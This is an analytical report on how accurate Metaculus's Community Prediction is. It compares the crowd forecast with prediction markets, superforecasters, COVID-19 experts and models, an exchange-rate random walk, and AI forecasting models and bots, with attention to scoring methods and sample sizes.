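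*FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) ranks Morris's own model first for control of the House. The model gave the Democrats a 98% chance, against 94.5% at Polymarket and 94% at Kalshi. The Democrats won, and with only one event to score, the highest forecast was bound to rank first, whether or not the evidence beforehand justified 98%.

The timing of the comparison also matters. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis of the same midterms, which found that the markets were no better than forecasts based on polls and other indicators for most of the race, but did better near Election Day as the polls became outdated. If 2022 was similar, the day-before comparison measured the markets when they were strongest.

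### The Astral Codex Ten contests

The main evidence on superforecasters comes from the Astral Codex Ten contests. In 2022, 508 people gave probabilities for 71 yes-or-no questions about the coming year. In 2023, about 3,300 people answered 50 questions. The next table shows the percentile at which each forecast would have placed among the entrants. The 2022 figures use only the 61 questions that also had market prices.

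| Forecast | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median individual superforecaster | 84th | 70th |
| Average of all entrants | 84th | 95th |
| Average of the superforecasters | 97th | between 95th and 98th |
| Prediction markets | 99.5th | 89th (Manifold only) |
| Metaculus | not included | 99.5th |

A group's average forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. Metaculus also combines many people's forecasts, so comparing it with the superforecasters' average is fairer than comparing it with the median superforecaster. There were 12 superforecasters in 2022 and 56 in 2023.

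Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) concludes that Metaculus beats prediction markets, superforecasters and the wisdom of crowds. However, it says the Metaculus forecast weights users by past performance, which fits the Metaculus Prediction and not the Community Prediction. The difference between the two was large in the 2022 midterms.

The conditions were also unequal. The 2023 contest had two modes. In "Blind Mode", which closed in January, entrants could spend at most five minutes on each question and couldn't see other people's forecasts. In "Full Mode", which closed in February, they could take as long as they liked, consult prediction markets and study all the Blind Mode answers. The winner of Full Mode consulted Metaculus for a few questions.

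The blog took its market figures from between their January and February scores, and probably did the same for Metaculus. Metaculus users therefore had unlimited time for research and perhaps a few more weeks of news than the Blind Mode entrants. Some questions were about prices, such as Bitcoin's, which a few more weeks of news can make much easier to forecast.

A placing can vary a lot from year to year. The markets reached the 99.5th percentile in 2022, when most of the prices came from Manifold markets with fewer than ten participants. In 2023, Manifold's markets averaged about 150 participants but reached only the 89th percentile. The blog calculated that the median forecast of 150 randomly chosen entrants would have done better.

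Percentiles also don't show how much scores differ. Among 3,300 entrants, the 98th and 99.5th percentiles are about 50 places apart, but the scores could still be close. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320* also reports that the scoring criteria were ambiguous, and that interpreting them differently produced a different list of winners.

On the other hand, luck explains less of Metaculus' placing than of a winner's. With thousands of entrants, some will come near the top by chance. Five of the 15 highest scorers from 2022 entered again in 2023, and on average they placed only at the 88th percentile. Metaculus was a single forecast that the blog had planned to include from the start, so its high placing is better evidence of skill. Based on the contest, the Metaculus Prediction was likely at least competitive with the superforecasters' average, though it had the advantage of more time.

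Metaculus took over the contest in 2024 and scored the forecasts that stood on 21 January. For 2025, Entropic Thoughts gives the crowd's Brier score as 0.17 on 32 binary questions. The blog's author scored 0.21 and placed 218th of 4,557, so the crowd was probably well inside the top 5%. Metaculus had deprecated the Metaculus Prediction by then, so the crowd's score is presumably the Community Prediction's. Neither year seems to have a separate score for superforecasters.

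### Good Judgment's superforecasters

Good Judgment Inc. combines the forecasts of its professional superforecasters into an aggregate. No published study seems to have scored this aggregate and the Community Prediction on the same questions.

Metaculus (2022) announced that the two organizations would forecast ten identical questions about data series from the website Our World in Data, at horizons of one to 100 years. A group of Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects from the top 2% of its users, represented the company, so the project was not designed to test the Community Prediction.

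Metaculus also asked the public these questions, and an average of 19 people answered each, according to its report *Forecasting Our World in Data*. The report shows the Metaculus Prediction for this public group. Only two of the five target years, 2023 and 2025, have passed, so a comparison on the ten shared subjects could use at most 20 outcomes.

Good Judgment has tested its superforecasters' aggregate against Polymarket instead. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski, who works for Good Judgment, compared the two on 25 meetings of the US, European, British and Japanese central banks. Each forecast gave probabilities for raising, holding or cutting interest rates. When scores were averaged within each meeting and then across meetings, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.102 and Polymarket's was 0.126. When they were averaged across all 1,756 daily forecasts, which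 gives more weight to meetings with more days of forecasts, the scores were 0.135 and 0.159. The 25 meetings are a better measure of the sample size than the 1,756 days, because a forecast changes little from one day to the next.

Good Judgment reported a similar result for the 2026 midterms in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Across 16 Senate races, the superforecasters' forecasts from the day before the vote scored 0.086, and Polymarket's scored 0.101. These figures assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided. With a Republican win, they would be 0.108 and 0.130. In Iowa, the only race where the two favored different candidates, the superforecasters gave the winner 52% and Polymarket gave him 43%. That race accounts for about 40% of the 0.015 gap.

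Neither test included Metaculus, and combining them with the other results doesn't show where it would rank. The Metaculus Prediction beat Polymarket in the 2022 midterms, and superforecasters beat Polymarket on interest rates, but those results don't show whether Metaculus or superforecasters are more accurate.

Comparing the sizes of their leads doesn't help either, because a lead on one topic may not carry over to another. Suppose superforecasters lead Polymarket by 0.02 on interest rates but trail it by 0.02 on elections, where Metaculus leads it by 0.01. Someone who had seen only the superforecasters' interest-rate results and Metaculus's election results would put superforecasters ahead by 0.01, even though Metaculus would be ahead of them by 0.03 on elections.

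## How does it compare with subject experts, statistical models and AI systems?

In small tests, Metaculus users have beaten infectious disease experts and roughly matched computer models of COVID-19, but they lost to a simple statistical model on exchange rates. Those tests mostly scored some other aggregate, so they are only weak evidence about the Community Prediction. The evidence on AI systems is more direct but goes out of date quickly. By mid-2026, the best general-purpose models were slightly less accurate than the Community Prediction, and the best specialized forecasting bots were probably more accurate.

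### Infectious disease experts

In spring 2020, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst were surveying infectious disease experts about COVID-19 every week. Metaculus joined in with a competition for its users, the Lightning Round. Each week it posted up to eight of the experts' questions and gave users 30 hours to answer, so that both groups would forecast under similar conditions. According to dan's announcement, *The Lightning Round Tournament*, both sets of forecasts went into a weekly report to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

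Metaculus published interim results after nine questions had resolved, one of them as Ambiguous. On four of the other eight, forecasters divided their probability among several ranges, such as ranges for the number of confirmed US cases on 10 May. Metaculus did better than the experts on all four, with an average Brier score of 0.30 compared with 0.66. On the 10 May question, it gave the correct range a probability of 63%, and the experts gave it 24%.

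These scores aren't comparable with Brier scores for binary questions, because this version evidently adds up the squared errors over all the ranges, which gives a maximum of 2. The experts' 0.66 is better than the 0.80 from dividing the probability evenly among five ranges.

The remaining four questions asked for a number. The percentages in the table are the errors of each group's median forecast.

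| Question | Outcome | Experts | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths by 9 May | 72,527 | 69,945 (3.6%) | 63,700 (12.2%) |
| Illinois deaths by 9 May | 3,349 | 2,784 (16.9%) | 2,570 (23.3%) |
| Louisiana deaths by 9 May | 2,267 | 2,814 (24.1%) | 2,200 (3.0%) |
| New daily cases in Georgia | 659 | 1,044 (58.4%) | 702 (6.5%) |
| Average error | | 25.8% | 11.2% |

Metaculus had a much lower average error than the experts, but each group was closer on two questions, and most of the gap comes from the Georgia question. Without it, the average errors are 14.9% for the experts and 12.8% for Metaculus.

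The ninth question asked how many US cases a tracking spreadsheet would show at 4 pm on 26 April. It was intended to ask for that day's figure, but its literal wording asked for the figure from 25 April, because the 26 April update would not yet have appeared. Users differed in which of the two figures they forecast. Metaculus's score would have been 1.10, much worse than the experts' 0.73.

Metaculus also gives averages that include this question, 0.51 for its users and 0.73 for the experts, but its two tables don't match. The second table omits a question on which Metaculus had a large lead, and it lists the experts' score on another as 0.77 instead of the 0.67 in the first table. Averaging all five questions gives 0.46 for Metaculus and either 0.68 or 0.70 for the experts. Including the disputed question therefore cuts Metaculus's lead from about 0.37 to between 0.22 and 0.24. Leaving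 it out seems fair, since the bad score was partly due to confusion about which day the question referred to.

Even so, eight questions about a few weeks of one epidemic are weak evidence, particularly when three of them are about deaths on the same day. Metaculus wrote the report itself and doesn't say which aggregate it scored. The experts' forecast was probably an aggregate too. *Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) describes what seems to be the same survey, whose organizers averaged the experts' forecasts with equal weights.

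McAndrew and colleagues also mention a British survey in which experts forecast COVID-19 more accurately than laypeople. But Metaculus users are not typical laypeople, and many had practice with this kind of question. The Lightning Round results suggest that such people can at least match experts when forecasting case and death counts a few weeks ahead. Expert knowledge might matter more in longer-range forecasts.

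### Models of COVID-19

*Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) compared human forecasts with computer models. The team, which included staff from Metaculus and Good Judgment, ran six monthly surveys from January to June 2021. It collected 2,021 forecasts from 404 people on 33 questions, looking one to three weeks ahead, and averaged the individual distributions with equal weights. For weekly US cases and deaths, it compared the average with the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble, which combined up to 48 models.

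For cases, the human forecast had an average error of 33.5%, compared with 32.8% for the ensemble. For deaths, the errors were 7% and 10%. The human forecast was closer to the truth in three of six months for cases and four of six for deaths, or seven of 12 overall. A coin tossed 12 times would land heads at least seven times about 39% of the time, so the two methods may well have been equally accurate. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes human forecasts as "often outperforming computational models".

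Only 71 of the 404 participants came from Metaculus and the other 333 came from Good Judgment Open, so the result is mostly about a different crowd. Equal weighting also differs from the Community Prediction's recency-weighted median.

McAndrew and colleagues analyzed the same series of surveys. They count the two platforms' users separately but score their forecasts together, so their paper doesn't give separate results for Metaculus either. They say the organizers asked only Metaculus users some extra questions, including those on vaccinations, hospital admissions and virus variants. If so, Codi and colleagues' results on those subjects come from Metaculus alone. The error on first vaccine doses fell from 18% in the first survey to 2% in the last, while the error on the prevalence of variants averaged 57%. Neither paper compares these forecasts with a model's.

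The second paper is also less favorable to the human forecasters on deaths. It scores whole distributions instead of medians, and it discards human forecasts made after the models' weekly deadline, which in January fell six days before the human survey closed. The human and model ensembles still performed similarly overall. But adding human forecasts to the models improved only the forecasts of cases. When the analysts weighted forecasters and models by past performance, the models did better on deaths. The human lead on deaths therefore seems to depend on the scoring method.

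Both papers cover a period when cases and deaths were mostly falling. McAndrew and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to an epidemic that is growing or near its peak.

### Exchange rates

Metaculus's clearest defeat is in *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform*, which scored the Metaculus Prediction on whether currencies would fall below a set value against the US dollar. The paper lists 13 questions, though its text implies 14. Eleven of those listed were about a fall of more than 15% in 2022, and the other two were about whether the British pound would fall to one dollar. The 61 forecasters in the 2022 series shared a small prize pool with the entrants on other questions.

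The benchmark was a random walk without drift, which assumes that tomorrow's exchange rate equals today's plus a random change:

x_{t+1} = x_t + ε_t, where ε_t ~ N(0, σ²).

Here σ is the standard deviation estimated from the currency's past values. Each day, the study simulated 10,000 paths to the end of the year. The model's probability was the share of paths that crossed the threshold. The calculation used only data that forecasters had at the time, so any of them could have done it.

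A formula gives nearly the same answer. The chance that a random walk touches a level at distance d within T days is about 2Φ(−d/(σ√T)), where σ is the typical daily move and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a currency has to fall another 10 percentage points, typically moves 0.6 points a day and has 100 trading days left, the chance is about 10%.

Economists have struggled to beat this model reliably. Traders can profit from any predictable movement, and their trades tend to remove it, so current exchange rates already reflect most public information.

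The random walk scored better than the Metaculus Prediction, with an average Brier score of 0.0421 against 0.0725. The crowd gave higher probabilities of a large fall. When it forecast 20%, the random walk gave about 16% on average. The Community Prediction made similar errors on long-range questions, where events also happened less often than the crowd forecast.

The study tested the difference with a method that allows for errors persisting from one day to the next, and found p < 0.000001. That overstates the evidence, because a surge in the dollar could have changed many of the outcomes at once. Only one question, on the Russian ruble, resolved Yes. With all 13 questions weighted equally, a forecast of 0% on every question would have scored 0.077, close to the crowd's score. The study concludes that the crowd showed considerable foresight because it beat the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast,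 but almost any low forecast would have done so on questions like these.

The comparison doesn't show that statistical models are better in general. The same paper cites research on mpox in which crowds outperformed statistical models overall, though the models were more accurate one week ahead. But for a question about whether a price will cross a threshold, it makes sense to calculate the probability implied by a random walk before relying on the crowd's forecast.

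### General-purpose AI models

In a project called FutureEval, Metaculus runs major AI models on most of its open questions with the same simple prompt. Each model searches the news, makes five forecasts and submits a combination of them. Metaculus then compares forecasters' log scores on the questions they have in common and converts the differences into a skill score, with OpenAI's older model GPT-4o set to 0.

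The leaderboard also includes two human baselines: the Community Prediction and forecasts from Metaculus' paid Pro Forecasters, whom it selects partly for their clear explanations. The scores below are from a June 2026 version of Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*. That page doesn't label the two human scores, but their order and Metaculus' other reports make it clear enough which is which.

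| Forecaster | Skill score |
|---|---|
| Pro Forecasters | 36.0 |
| Community Prediction | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.1 |

The Community Prediction's lead of 2.8 points over the best model is small. It is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome 70% and giving it 68%. The Pro Forecasters' lead over the Community Prediction is equivalent to the difference between 70% and 61%.

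The models apparently made these forecasts without seeing the Community Prediction. The prompt reproduced in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* contains the question, its background and resolution criteria, a news summary and the date, but not the Community Prediction. A news search might occasionally find it.

The scores are less precise than they look. The human baselines cover every question since the first model started, while each model's score covers only its first year of forecasts, so the comparison relies partly on other forecasters' predictions to link the different question sets. The leaderboard also gives no margin of error for the crowd's lead.

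That lead may already be gone. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) estimates that leading models improve by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, a model released three or four months after Claude Opus 4.5 would match the Community Prediction.

### Specialized bots

Outside developers build more elaborate bots, which might use several search services and combine forecasts from several models. In Metaculus' fall 2025 tournament, the five best scored 5 to 11 points per question more than a simple bot using the same underlying model. An extra five points would have put the best model on the June leaderboard above the Community Prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* made a similar extrapolation and put the best bots at about 31 in July 2026, but nobody measured this directly.

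Metaculus has repeatedly tested a team of the best bots against a team of Pro Forecasters on the same questions. If the bots give the actual outcome probability b and the Pros give it p, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), so a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column of the table converts the average score into a probability.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Bots' forecast when Pros say 70% |
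|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 69% |

The spring 2026 comparison used 99 questions. Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on other questions, which avoids picking bots that were just lucky on these 99. It also hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. The Pros had three days to forecast each question, and the bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of that period, so neither side had much more recent news than the other.

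The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins. A single question can greatly affect this kind of score. In early 2025, the Pros gave a 0.7% chance that a Metaculus bot would finish in the top 100 of a forecasting cup, while the bots gave 81%. A bot did finish in the top 100, which gave the bots a 475-point advantage on that question. Averaged over 99 questions, that is 4.8 points per question, more than the Pros' lead in spring 2026.

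In the spring 2026 comparison, which covered 99 questions, the bot team trailed the Pros by only about one point, and the top bot alone trailed them by 4.5. The comparison did not include the Community Prediction, but the Pros lead it by almost 14 points on the June leaderboard. The best bots were therefore probably more accurate than the Community Prediction would have been, unless the Pros' lead over it was much smaller than usual on those 99 questions.

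Bots also compete against ordinary users in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament. In spring 2026, Metaculus' simple Claude Sonnet 4.5 bot came 33rd of 1,130 participants, and Astral Codex Ten reports that a bot from the company Preseen came third. In an earlier cup, a bot from the start-up Mantic finished five places behind the Community Prediction.

A high rank in the cup doesn't show that a bot beats the Community Prediction, which outperforms nearly all individual users and has ranked in the top ten on the site's main leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. Luck also has a large effect on the top ranks because a cup has only about 50 questions. Bots can update their forecasts around the clock, which helps when a tournament averages scores over time. They may also be able to see the crowd's forecast once Metaculus reveals it, and neither Metaculus' summary nor Astral Codex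 Ten rules this out.

### AI results from other question sets

Some claims that AI has overtaken the crowd rest on weaker comparisons. In 2024, Phan and colleagues tested an AI system on 177 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. Its Brier score was 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952 on the same questions. But the system scored 0.0999 before the researchers recalibrated its probabilities, a correction they didn't apply to the crowd. The final gap of 0.0018 is also small. One confident error, such as giving 90% to something that doesn't happen, would add 0.0046 to the system's average.

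Another risk of testing on resolved questions is that a search can return articles written after the event. Metaculus says this may have happened here, and that another researcher did not get the same result on different questions.

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, reports that leading models "ostensibly surpass the human crowd". OpenAI's o3 scored 0.1352 on questions from Metaculus' 2024 bot tournaments. Lu compares this with crowd scores of 0.149 and 0.121 from two earlier studies, but those studies used different questions, and Lu acknowledges that such scores aren't directly comparable. The 95% interval for o3's score, about 0.116 to 0.154, also includes both crowd scores.

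In August 2026, Good Judgment responded to Astral Codex Ten's essay with a broader objection about ForecastBench, a leaderboard that compares AI models with superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports difficulty-adjusted ForecastBench scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model at the time. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch objected that the superforecasters' forecasts were two years old and that newer models were answering entirely different questions, and called for a contest in which both sides answer the same questions under the same conditions.

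Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound because an adjustment for difficulty can only estimate how superforecasters would have done on the new questions. The objection also applies in part to Metaculus' leaderboard, where the crowd and the models answered only some of the same questions. It applies much less to the spring 2026 contest between bots and Pros, who answered the same 99 questions at nearly the same time. Hatch also notes that Metaculus' Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, so matching the Pros doesn't show that bots have matched superforecasters.
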